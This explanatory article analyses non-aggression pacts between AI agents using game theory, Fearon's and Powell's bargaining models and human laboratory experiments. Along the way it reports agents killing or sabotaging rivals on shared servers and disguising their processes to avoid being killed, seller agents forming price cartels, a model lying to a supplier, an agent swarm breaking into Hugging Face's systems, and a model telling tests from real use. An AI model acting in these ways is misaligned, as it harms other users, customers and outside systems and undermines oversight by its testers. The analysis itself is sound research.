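# Non-aggression pacts between autonomous AI agents: negotiating them, making them hold and testing them

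## What a non-aggression pact between AI agents is

A non-aggression pact between AI agents is a promise they make to each other not to destroy, seize or disable what another agent holds or needs in order to act. The name comes from diplomacy. Lanoszka (2025), in *Non-aggression pacts*, dates the first treaty with that name, between the Soviet Union and Turkey, to 1925. AI agents have begun to face a problem similar to that of states, now that people give them long tasks and access to the same machines and markets.

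Suppose three agents have administrator access to the server that runs a website's program. Each agent works for a different user, who has told it to rewrite the program in a different programming language (Rust, TypeScript or Go). The site can run only one version. Each agent can delete the others' files, stop their programs or lock them out of the server. Following its own instructions far enough will lead an agent to do this, even without any ill will. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment with almost exactly this set-up, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use.

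A pact for this server might forbid each agent from touching the others' files, processes and access rights until the three users have agreed on a language. It would stop the damage without settling the dispute over the language.

### Agents, principals and aggression

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each one. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, agents interact with online services, physical infrastructure and one another for long periods with no human in between, which is how conflicts between them arise.

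An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an agent can have several. In its system card (a report on tests before release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) grades how well a model weighs conflicting instructions from Anthropic, the business that deploys it and the user.

Aggression is an act meant to destroy, seize or disable what another agent holds or needs. Intention matters because agents can also ruin each other's work without meaning to. In another of its experiments, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests got 117 jobs accepted. Every agent lost something it needed, though each was only trying to get its own jobs through. A rule for taking turns might have helped them, but a pact against aggression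 would not have.

Intentions are hard to see from outside, so states have also tried to define aggression by listing acts. In 1933, the Soviet Union and its neighbours signed two treaties in London that defined the aggressor as the first state to declare war, invade, attack with its armed forces, blockade a coast, or support armed bands that cross from its territory into another's. Most of these acts have counterparts on a server. Deleting another agent's files resembles invasion, cutting off its network access resembles a blockade, and a script that keeps killing its processes after the script's author has moved on resembles an armed band. Lanoszka also reports the long-standing objection that a hostile party can design its acts to fall just outside such a list.

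### Agreements that resemble a pact

The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues, who compiled a dataset of military agreements, distinguish two promises that diplomats often put in one treaty. Parties to a non-aggression pact promise not to attack each other, while parties to a neutrality pact promise not to support anyone who acts against another party.

The coding rule for a non-aggression promise, reproduced in the Quality of Government Institute's entry *Non-Aggression Obligation*, requires an active undertaking to refrain from force or to settle all disputes peacefully. Respect for the other side's sovereignty or a shared belief that force is inadmissible is not enough. By the same standard, an agent that writes "I respect my colleagues' work" in a shared file has not made a non-aggression promise.

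Under the rule in QoG's *Neutrality Obligation*, a state makes a neutrality promise when it undertakes to stay out of a partner's conflict with a third party, or not to help that third party in any way. On the server, the Go agent would be promising the TypeScript agent not to lend its password to the Rust agent. It could keep that promise and still delete the TypeScript agent's files itself, so neither the neutrality promise nor the non-aggression promise includes the other.

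A defensive alliance requires more than a non-aggression pact. QoG's *Defensive Obligation* counts only promises of active military support when a partner is attacked, which for the Go agent would mean stepping in to restore the files or stop the attacker. Leeds and colleagues classify all these agreements as alliances. Lanoszka objects that an alliance is mainly directed at an outside adversary, while the parties to a non-aggression pact mainly renounce force against one another. Under the broader definition, the two Koreas' 1991 pact would make North Korea an ally of South Korea.

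A ceasefire ends a fight already under way, such as when agents switch off scripts they have been using against each other. It becomes a non-aggression pact only if the agents also promise not to start again.

Price collusion is not a non-aggression pact, but it is easier to confuse with one because the parties describe it as a way to keep the peace. When Anthropic gave three to eight competing seller agents a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. A seller that cuts its price does not destroy, seize or disable anything its rival holds. It offers customers a better deal, and a promise to stop doing so takes that deal away from them. Predatory pricing, where a seller accepts losses to drive a rival out of business, is closer to aggression.

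These distinctions affect what researchers can learn from pacts between states. Researchers disagree about whether non-aggression pacts reduce war. Lanoszka attributes part of this disagreement to loose definitions, noting that only 29 of the 137 agreements in one leading study are called non-aggression pacts, and that many of the rest are treaties of friendship between newly independent countries. Studies of AI agents could have the same problem if they counted every truce, cartel and polite message as a pact.

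### Where the question arises today

The clearest cases come from shared code and servers, and not all of them were staged experiments. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted a passage from Anthropic's card about Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. According to the passage, a faulty set-up sometimes placed agents in the same directory, with the same files and usage limits. Many of them killed the agents they shared these with, and some gave their own processes false names to avoid being killed.

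In markets, aggression between AI agents has so far appeared only in simulations. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson recalls that Claude models formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods without aggression. They bargained over employees' belongings and closed the deals without going back to the owners for approval.

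Strategy games are an older setting for testing these pacts. In the board game Diplomacy, players promise not to invade each other, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Attacks are part of the game and do no harm outside it, which makes them easy to study. For the same reason, they may not show how agents would behave in other settings.

The highest-stakes setting, in which agents act for rival organisations or states, remains largely hypothetical. A SIPRI essay imagines two states whose cyber agents, one attacking and one defending, each learn that more aggressive behaviour works better and draw their owners into an escalating conflict. Part of this became real in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But those agents were cooperating with each other, and Anderson describes the problem as collusion, so a non-aggression pact among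 them would not have protected anyone outside the swarm.

### How AI agents differ from states as parties

Unlike a state, an AI agent can be copied at will by its operator, which makes it unclear who has agreed to a pact. If the pact binds only the running copy that agreed to it, that copy can comply while another attacks. Copies also tend to behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If one copy misreads a clause, many others will probably misread it at the same time.

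Operators also replace agents with new versions, and a new version may not share its predecessor's habits. Andon Labs, which ran the vending test, found that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it to control the competitor's prices. According to Anthropic's card, similar traits had appeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but not in Opus 4.8, so the conduct had disappeared and then returned in a later release. When a state changes government, treaty law and a standing bureaucracy usually keep its promises in force, but agents have no settled equivalent.

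Agents are also more open than states in one respect. An operator can show the other side an agent's instructions, code and activity log, whereas no government can show the intentions of its cabinet. This openness is only partial, because, as SIPRI points out, the computations inside current agents are hard to understand and the same input does not always produce the same output. Trial runs are also an imperfect check, since an agent that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Anthropic reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 distinguished genuine records of use from synthetic copies in 84% of paired comparisons when testers asked it to.

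Finally, an agent acts on instructions from a principal who may not know about the pact. QoG's *Member of an Alliance* treats a formal agreement between states as an official act between authorised representatives, but an agent's authority is often much less clear. A user who asks for a program in TypeScript has not clearly authorised the agent to concede the choice of language to a rival, yet in some of Anthropic's runs agents conceded it after losing a contest they had organised themselves. The principal can also order the agent to break its promise, or switch the agent off.

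### The attack game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game specifies the players, their options and the payoffs, which are numbers showing how good each outcome is for each player. In the attack game, agents A and B each decide once whether to attack or refrain, without seeing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

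| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by refraining. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by refraining. A does better by attacking in either case, and because the game is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

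That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by attacking. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Even if both agents are sincere when they agree to refrain, each would still gain 2 by attacking while the other refrains. For a pact to hold here, something has to reduce by more than 2 the reward for attacking an opponent who refrains.

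Suppose that reward falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because the attacker damages part of what it wanted to seize, while the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better to refrain if B refrains (3 against 2) and to attack if B attacks (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice, mutual restraint and mutual attack. This is called an assurance game, and restraint in it is stable provided that each side expects it of the other.

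If A believes B will refrain with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from attacking. Refraining is therefore better when *p* is more than one half. In the original game, the average payoff from attacking is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That is more than 3*p* for any value of *p*, so attacking is better however much A trusts B.

The two games therefore call for different pacts. The attack game needs enforcement, such as a penalty or a mechanism that makes attack impossible. In the assurance game, the pact has to give each agent confidence that the other will refrain, and a clear agreement with some way of checking on the other side may be enough. Even in this game, a promise alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that has already decided to attack gets 2 if its opponent refrains and 1 if its opponent attacks, so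 it also has reason to promise peace. Proof that the agent has deleted its attack scripts would be stronger evidence.

The parties can't always tell which game they are in. On the server, disabling an unresisting rival may well be worth 5 if each user cares only about getting the chosen language. If the users would be furious about any sabotage, it may be worth 2 or less. An agent that mistakes the first situation for the second, and trusts a promise that nothing enforces, gets 0.

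### The shared-resource example

Neither version of the game deals with who gets what. Suppose A and B contest a resource worth 100 to each of them, such as a block of computing time. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the winner takes the whole resource. Each side also loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, so an agreed division would save them 20 in total.

The example assumes that both agents know these odds, that the odds will not shift and that the agents can split the resource in any proportion. In real disputes, one or more of these assumptions is often false. The textbook site AI Safety Book lists uncertainty about a rival, shifts in power and indivisible stakes among the reasons agents might fight when they could have bargained.

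## Working out whether any settlement beats fighting

An agent has reason to settle only if the settlement gives it more than fighting would. An agent's fight value is what it expects to get from fighting, after costs. In the shared-resource example, A's fight value is 60 − 10 = 50 and B's is 40 − 10 = 30. Together they expect to get 80 from fighting over a resource worth 100.

Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than a fight. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is what the two sides together would lose by fighting.

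### Fearon's argument

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this calculation. He assumes that each side loses something by fighting, whoever wins. He makes three further assumptions. The first is that there is one true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. The second is that neither party likes gambling for its own sake, so each values getting half of the stake for certain at least as highly as an even chance of getting all of it. The third is that the parties can divide the stake at any point.

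Let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be A's and B's costs of fighting as fractions of the stake. If both sides are indifferent to risk, A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers any division that leaves A less than *p* + *b*. Because both costs are positive, *p* − *a* is always lower than *p* + *b*, so some division is better for both sides than fighting. In the example, the two limits are 0.5 and 0.7. The range is wider if the sides dislike risk.

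If such a division always exists, a fight between rational parties needs a further explanation, and Fearon argues that several familiar ones fail. Positive fight values are not enough, because although each agent would rather fight than walk away with nothing, it would get more from a division inside the range. The lack of an authority to stop an attack explains why A can attack, but not why it would choose to lose 10 by fighting when it could lose less by making a deal.

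He finds two explanations that work. The parties may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a deal, for instance because power is about to shift or because striking first brings an advantage. He considers indivisible stakes a logically possible third explanation, but a less convincing one.

Whether a non-aggression pact beats fighting depends on what each agent would hold while the pact lasts. Suppose A has 40 units of computing time and B has 60, and they promise not to attack each other and to keep what they have. If fighting is worth 50 units to A and 30 to B, A would do better to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls such a party dissatisfied. The pact becomes worthwhile for A if B also hands over more than 10 units, and B can give up to 30 before it would rather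 fight. Adding a transfer can therefore make a pact work when a promise of peace alone would fail.

The range also narrows when each side would lose less by fighting. If each side lost only 1, A's share would have to lie between 59 and 61, and a small error about the odds could make it look as if no settlement would work. Some fights between software agents may be like this, since deleting a rival's files takes a single command. But fighting also leads to lost work and angry users, which an agent may fail to count.

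### Making an offer to an opponent of unknown strength

Now suppose B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A weak B has the original fight value of 30. Against a strong B, A wins with probability 0.3, so B's fight value is 70 − 10 = 60 and A's is 30 − 10 = 20. A makes one offer. B accepts if the offer is at least its fight value and otherwise fights.

| A offers B | A gets if B is weak | A gets if B is strong |
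|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 (B accepts) | 40 (B accepts) |
| 30 | 70 (B accepts) | 20 (B fights) |

No other offer is better for A. If A offers between 30 and 60, a weak B gets more than it needs and a strong B still fights. If A offers less than 30, both fight. If A thinks B is weak with probability *q*, offering 30 gives A an average of 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 50*q*. That is more than the certain 40 from offering 60 whenever *q* is above 0.4.

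At *q* = 0.5 the low offer is worth 45, so A gambles, and half of such encounters end in a fight. In each of these fights, A and the strong B would both have done better with a settlement giving A any share between 20 and 40, but A made the best choice given what it knew. At even odds, A would stop gambling if a fight cost it more than 20 instead of 10. Fearon proves a similar result for a range of possible opponents. If A's own costs are low enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

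*War Is in the Error Term* argues from this kind of model that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came down heads. In the example, A makes the same offer whether the encounter ends peacefully or in a fight. An investigator might therefore find that neither agent made a mistake. It would be more useful to ask what made the gamble attractive, such as A's low costs of fighting or its belief that B was probably weak.

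### Why A does not believe B's own report

A cannot learn how strong B is by asking. If A gave 60 to every opponent that claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim and get 60 instead of 30, so A ignores the claim and offers 30. Fearon proves this for a model in which A does not know how costly B would find a war. If announcements are free and A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

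Even true warnings can fail for this reason. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning did little to change German leaders' beliefs.

A signal of strength is informative only if a weak B would not want to send it. Suppose A would offer 70 to an opponent it knew to be strong. A weak B would gain 40 by passing for strong, while a strong B would gain only 10 over its fight value. Sending the signal therefore has to reduce a weak B's payoff by more than 40 and a strong B's by less than 10. Agents might achieve this with a demonstration, such as taking over a decoy server that both have agreed to use as a target. A capable agent could do this with little effort, while a weak one might not be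 able to do it at all. States often have to rely on steps such as mobilising troops, which Fearon notes can raise the risk of the war they are meant to prevent.

An agent may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so. Revealing a war plan also helps the other side prepare for it. Similarly, an agent that proves its strength by pointing to a flaw in A's defences gives A the chance to repair it.

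Private information cannot explain every fight. In the example, A offers 60 as soon as it learns that B is strong, which removes the reason to fight. Powell points out that civil wars often continue for years after both sides have a good idea of each other's strength, and that in 1939 Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it learned more about his aims. If two agents could read each other's code and logs and still kept fighting, hidden strength would be an unlikely cause and a commitment problem a likelier one.

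### Agents that misjudge their chances

Agents can also disagree about the odds when neither is hiding anything. If each believes it would win with probability 0.75, each values fighting at 65. Satisfying both would take 130, but there is only 100 to divide. With costs of 10 each, they can find a deal only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1.2.

On a strict definition of rationality, two agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. Fearon therefore leaves the errors that lead them to different estimates out of his theory, though he suspects these errors may cause more disagreements about strength than military secrets do. He knew of no clear case in which leaders facing a stubborn opponent had concluded that it must be stronger than they had thought.

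Language models have shown the same weakness in debates. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested ten models in paired debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, every model privately gave its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last, even though the models had read their opponents' arguments by then. In 61.7% of the 60 debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, the average still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%.

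If two agents were as confident as the average debater at the end, they would find an acceptable way to divide a resource of 100 only if fighting cost them more than 66 in total. Telling the models the true odds helped a great deal. When Prasad and Nguyen had copies of a model debate each other and told each side that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% and ended at 57.1%, and the two sides never both went above 75% in the same debate. Two estimates of 57.1% add up to about 114%, which leaves a small range of acceptable deals in the shared-resource example. Giving both agents a neutral estimate before they bargain therefore looks like a precaution that takes little effort, provided that someone can produce one.

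A debate is only a rough substitute for a fight. The models had nothing real to lose, and they date from early 2025 or before. But the experiment showed no link between overconfidence and a model's size or benchmark results, so it gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will fix it.

### Indivisible stakes

In the dispute over the website's language, the agents cannot divide the stake, because the site can run only one version. Fearon argues that parties can usually make such a stake divisible by compensating the loser with money or a concession on another issue, taking turns, or drawing lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. On the server, the agents that gave up their language could receive more computing time for other work.

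Outside pressures often rule these deals out. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Presumably nobody suggested that the candidates alternate every few years, because no country would have accepted it. Similarly, an agent may be unable to settle for extra computing time because its principal has no use for it.

Powell shows that a lottery can still beat fighting when no compensation is possible. Suppose only one agent can hold a resource worth 100. A lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 has the same odds as the fight but avoids its losses. It is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while fighting is worth 50 and 30. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.5 and 0.7 also leaves both better off. Even agents that enjoy risk should prefer a lottery with the same odds as the fight, because it is the same gamble without the losses from fighting.

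Whichever agent loses the draw gets nothing, so it still has a reason to fight, because fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem and compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

Software agents can at least make the draw fair. Each picks a secret number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would expose any later change. Both then reveal their numbers. One agent wins if the sum is odd, and the other wins if it is even. For unequal odds, they can use a larger range of numbers. But an agent that sees it has lost can still refuse to reveal its number, or attack.

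A contest, like those that agents organised in some of Anthropic's server runs, is another substitute. Its odds matter as much as a lottery's. If A would win a speed test nine times out of ten, B should refuse, because it can expect only 10 from the test but 30 from fighting. A contest also takes effort, which uses up part of the saving from not fighting. Its advantage over a lottery is that it may select the better program, and principals may find that result easier to accept.

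### Agents that value harm to the other side

So far, we have assumed that each agent cares only about what it gets. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, intrinsically wants to frustrate others' preferences. Fighting is less bad for such an agent, because the other side's losses partly make up for its own.

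Suppose B subtracts *s* from its own payoff for every unit A gets. If A's share is *x*, a settlement is worth 100 − *x* − *sx* to B, and a fight is worth 30 − 50*s*. B therefore accepts a settlement only if *x* is at most (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*). If A is equally spiteful, it insists on at least (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*).

| Weight on the other's gains (*s*) | A's possible share if only B is spiteful | A's possible share if both are |
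|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 | 50 to 70 |
| 0.5 | 50 to 63.3 | 56.7 to 63.3 |
| 1 | 50 to 60 | 60 only |
| 2 | 50 to 56.7 | none |

At *s* = 1, an agent cares only about its lead over the other. Fighting lowers both sides' payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't change the expected lead, and two such agents have nothing to gain by avoiding a fight. If they are more spiteful, they prefer fighting to every possible division.

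Training could produce this kind of preference. If developers repeatedly keep whichever of two competing agents scores higher, lowering the rival's score helps an agent as much as raising its own, which comes close to *s* = 1. Macé and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to imitate people could learn to value revenge from examples of people retaliating without gaining anything.

Spite can benefit the agent that has it. If A makes the only offer and knows the odds, it can keep 70 against an ordinary B but only 60 against a B with *s* = 1, so spite raises B's share from 30 to 40. A developer who removes spite from an agent may therefore expose it to worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know the agent has changed. They are less sure that developers could remove spite from an AI whose goals had already gone wrong. Testing for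 spite is also difficult, because an agent that punishes an attacker out of spite may act just like one that punishes to deter the next attack.

### Which causes should weaken between AI agents

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, applies Fearon's puzzle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It finds some reason for optimism that AGIs could overcome problems of private information and commitment. An AGI could reveal private information by letting its opponent inspect a copy of it, and two AGIs could commit to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

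In the example with a weak or strong B, inspection would end the fighting. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A's average payoff would rise from 45 to 55. B would gain nothing, since A would still offer each type exactly its fight value, so B might not bother to allow inspection. Clifton and colleagues describe a process that can still lead agents to disclose their strength. The strongest agents reveal theirs so that weaker ones will give way. The next strongest then have nothing to gain from silence, and so on until only the weakest have anything to hide. The process can break down if an agent cannot show its strength without also exposing a weakness, though it might disclose both in return for a binding promise not to exploit the weakness.

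Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why these problems may persist. First, an agent that takes the time to redesign itself to be transparent may fall behind its rivals. Second, AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build reliable successors. Third, some agents may be too complex for anyone to work out how willing they are to fight without running resource-intensive simulations. The second reason fits current agents fairly well, since they can kill each other's processes but have no dependable way to read each other's intentions.

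Greater capability may also bring harder disputes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares advanced AI systems to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. It adds that agents that serve their users faithfully will inherit some of their users' conflicts.

Another cause of fighting, miscoordination, may get worse as agents become better at binding themselves. Suppose A commits to accepting no less than 65 while B, at the same moment, commits to accepting no less than 45. Either demand alone would leave the other side more than its fight value, but together they come to 110, so the agents fight. Fearon leaves this cause out because he assumes that the parties will find a mutually beneficial outcome if one exists. Clifton and colleagues add it as a separate cause. Making commitments more credible can't remove it, because an agent sometimes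 has to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

They also warn that partial improvements could do harm, since agents whose threats are more credible may make more threats and then have to carry some out. Their evidence is unpublished modelling by their own organisation, which is a reason to test such improvements but does not establish that they do harm.

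## Testing whether the promises would still be kept later

A division inside the bargaining range gives each agent more today than a fight would. A pact holds only if the agents also expect this to stay true. If one agent will later gain by breaking the deal and the other knows it, they have a commitment problem, and they may fight before either has broken a promise.

Powell examines three forms of the problem: power may be about to shift, one side may gain by striking first, or a concession may strengthen the other side. He argues that a large, rapid shift in power underlies all three. The first two forms matter most for a non-aggression pact.

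### When power is about to shift

Suppose the resource in the shared-resource example yields 100 today and 100 tomorrow, and the winner of a fight today keeps both. A still wins with probability 0.6, and each side still loses 10 by fighting. Fighting today is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B, so both would do better by splitting the 200 into 120 for A and 80 for B.

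Suppose B is about to become much stronger, so that A's chance of winning tomorrow will be only 0.1. A's fight value tomorrow will then be 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, and if B makes the offers tomorrow, it has no reason to offer more than that. B can give A at most all of today's 100, so peace is worth at most 100 to A, and A attacks now because fighting is worth 110. B could promise A another 20 tomorrow, but when tomorrow came, B would do better to keep the 20. Peace survives only if A's chance of winning tomorrow is at least 0.2, which makes its fight value tomorrow at least 10.

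This can happen even if neither agent is dishonest or mistaken. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising side would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining side would like to accept, but both know the guarantee would later be worthless.

Powell's general condition for when peace breaks down does not depend on who makes the offers. The most that B can credibly give A is everything there is to divide, minus what B could get by fighting from tomorrow on. If this is less than A's fight value today, A fights. Let *V* be the total to be divided, *F*(A) and *F*(B) the two fight values today, and *F*′(B) B's fight value from tomorrow on. Leaving out Powell's discount for future payoffs, the condition for a fight is:

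*F*′(B) − *F*(B) > *V* − [*F*(A) + *F*(B)]

The left side is how much B's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two parties would save by not fighting. Peace fails when B's power grows by more than the surplus.

The two-day example does not meet Powell's condition. B's fight value rises by 10, from 70 to 80, which is less than the surplus of 200 − 180 = 20. A attacks anyway because B makes tomorrow's offers and would keep everything saved by avoiding a fight then. If A made those offers, it could claim the 20, and peace would be worth up to 120 to it. Choosing who makes the later offers can therefore prevent some fights, but not those that meet Powell's condition.

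A third day is enough to meet the condition. Fighting today would be worth 170 to A and 110 to B, which again leaves a surplus of 20. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.1 from tomorrow on, fighting tomorrow will be worth 170 to B, a shift of 60 from today. A can then get at most 100 today and 30 later through peace. That total of 130 is less than the 170 A would get by fighting today, so A attacks no matter which side makes the offers. The table gives the lowest later chance of winning at which A would still keep the peace.

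| Days the resource lasts | If B makes the later offers | If A makes the later offers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The longer the resource lasts, the smaller the decline that A will tolerate, partly because each side still loses only 10 in a fight, however much is at stake. Powell also considers fights that destroy a fixed fraction of everything the resource will ever yield. If that fraction is one fifth and the sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present, A attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 0.25. A shift in power is therefore more dangerous for agents that can seize a lasting resource with little damage than for agents whose fights would ruin it.

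### When striking first pays

In the earlier example of a single resource worth 100, assume that neither side's strength is going to change. If attacking first adds *f* to a side's chance of winning, A can expect 50 + 100*f* from striking first, and B can expect 30 + 100*f*. A's share must be between 50 + 100*f* and 70 − 100*f* to remove both temptations. That range is 55 to 65 when *f* = 0.05, and only a share of exactly 60 works when *f* = 0.1. If *f* is any higher, no division removes both temptations.

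Some deals would still be better for both sides than the fight they end up in. If *f* is 0.15 and A strikes first, A gets 65 and B gets 15, so both would be better off with a split that gives A 75 and B 25. But B could get 45 by striking first, so A can't rely on B to accept 25 and stay peaceful.

Powell treats this as another shift in power. If A chooses to talk, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly describe a choice between striking first and letting the opponent gain the advantage.

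This form of the problem probably fits software agents better than it fits most armies. On the server from the first section, the first agent to change the administrator password may lock the others out for good, which would make *f* very large. A pact there would need more than a fair division. The operators could also keep backups and control of access out of the agents' reach, so that a surprise attack gains little.

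### Concessions that strengthen the other side

The third form arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Computing time is similar, because an agent that wins more of it can run more copies of itself and then demand more.

Powell reports that, in a later model by Fearon, the two sides never fight, even before the first concession, if each small concession changes the chance of winning only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the weaker side just willing to give way. Fighting can break out when a small concession changes the chance of winning abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might. If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, Powell calculates that this chance must jump by at least 0.25 to make war certain. An hour of computing time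 is unlikely to have such an effect, but the administrator password could, so agents should be much more careful about trading it.

Powell also describes a separate problem, in which the resources spent on defence make peace less attractive than war. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Suppose A and B split the two-day resource 60 to 40 each day, with no shift in power. A gets 120, which is 10 more than from fighting. If A must spend more than 5 a day guarding its files, and victory would end that spending, A does better to attack. Over ten days, just over 1 a day would be enough. A pact that leaves both agents constantly on guard may therefore fail even if neither has broken it before.

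### Laboratory tests with people

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested the effect of shifting power on 72 student participants. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection led to a lottery that cost each player 0.2 and gave the winner the resource for the rest of the game. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 after that, so the responder was strongest at the start. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.3 in one group and 0.7 in the other.

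If the game was likely to end soon, a responder interested only in money should have accepted any first offer of at least 0.73. If it was likely to continue, the responder should have rejected even an offer of the whole resource, because later offers would be so much worse.

Once the players had some experience, they rejected 63% of first offers in the group with the longer expected game and 51% in the other group. This difference could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, where the rejection rates were 61% and 35%, respectively. In the first run, when the players were still inexperienced, the two groups' overall rejection rates were almost identical.

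The players moved only part of the way towards the theory's prediction. With a long future ahead, they accepted 39% of generous offers that, in theory, they should have refused, and so avoided many fights. Tingley also gave the longer version of the game to students on a game theory course. Those who had already attended a lecture on repeated games were 9% more likely to reject a first offer, though the margin of error included zero. If experience does push players towards the theory's prediction, agents that reason well about strategy may be more likely than people to start preventive fights.

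Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, tested whether people honour a lottery they are free to ignore. They put 198 participants in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair could let a coin flip decide who got an indivisible prize of 100. If either player refused to flip or rejected the result, both spent money on a contest in which each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each would spend 25 and expect a net gain of 25, so the loser of the flip, who would get nothing by accepting the result, had a reason to reject it.

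| How the pair came to use the coin | Pairs that used it | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds that avoided a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at no cost | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| By choice, at no cost | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| By choice, for a fee of 5 each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most players who lost the coin toss kept the peace, although nothing forced them to. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying the fee to use the coin signaled a willingness to cooperate. But the fee also discouraged most pairs from using the coin, so there were more contests overall. An entry fee may therefore help identify agents that will keep a pact, but it may not make fighting less common. Some pairs that never used the coin still did very well, apparently because they spent very little on their contests.

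These results are encouraging for pacts over indivisible stakes, but they don't show how people would behave when power is shifting. The players' strength never changed, and they knew they would meet the same partner again, which gave a loser another reason to accept the result.

### How far an argument about AI and humanity applies to two AI agents

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to conflict between people and artificial general intelligence. It covers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little to lose by fighting.

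Besides disagreement about who would win, he gives two reasons such a conflict could become violent. The first is that AI power may grow quickly and unevenly. More data and computing power make systems more capable, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may start to improve themselves. Any bargain would then soon be out of date. The second is a lack of focal points, the obvious stopping places that let enemies limit a war without much negotiation. Human armies can agree to spare cities or respect a border partly because both sides have them, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory.

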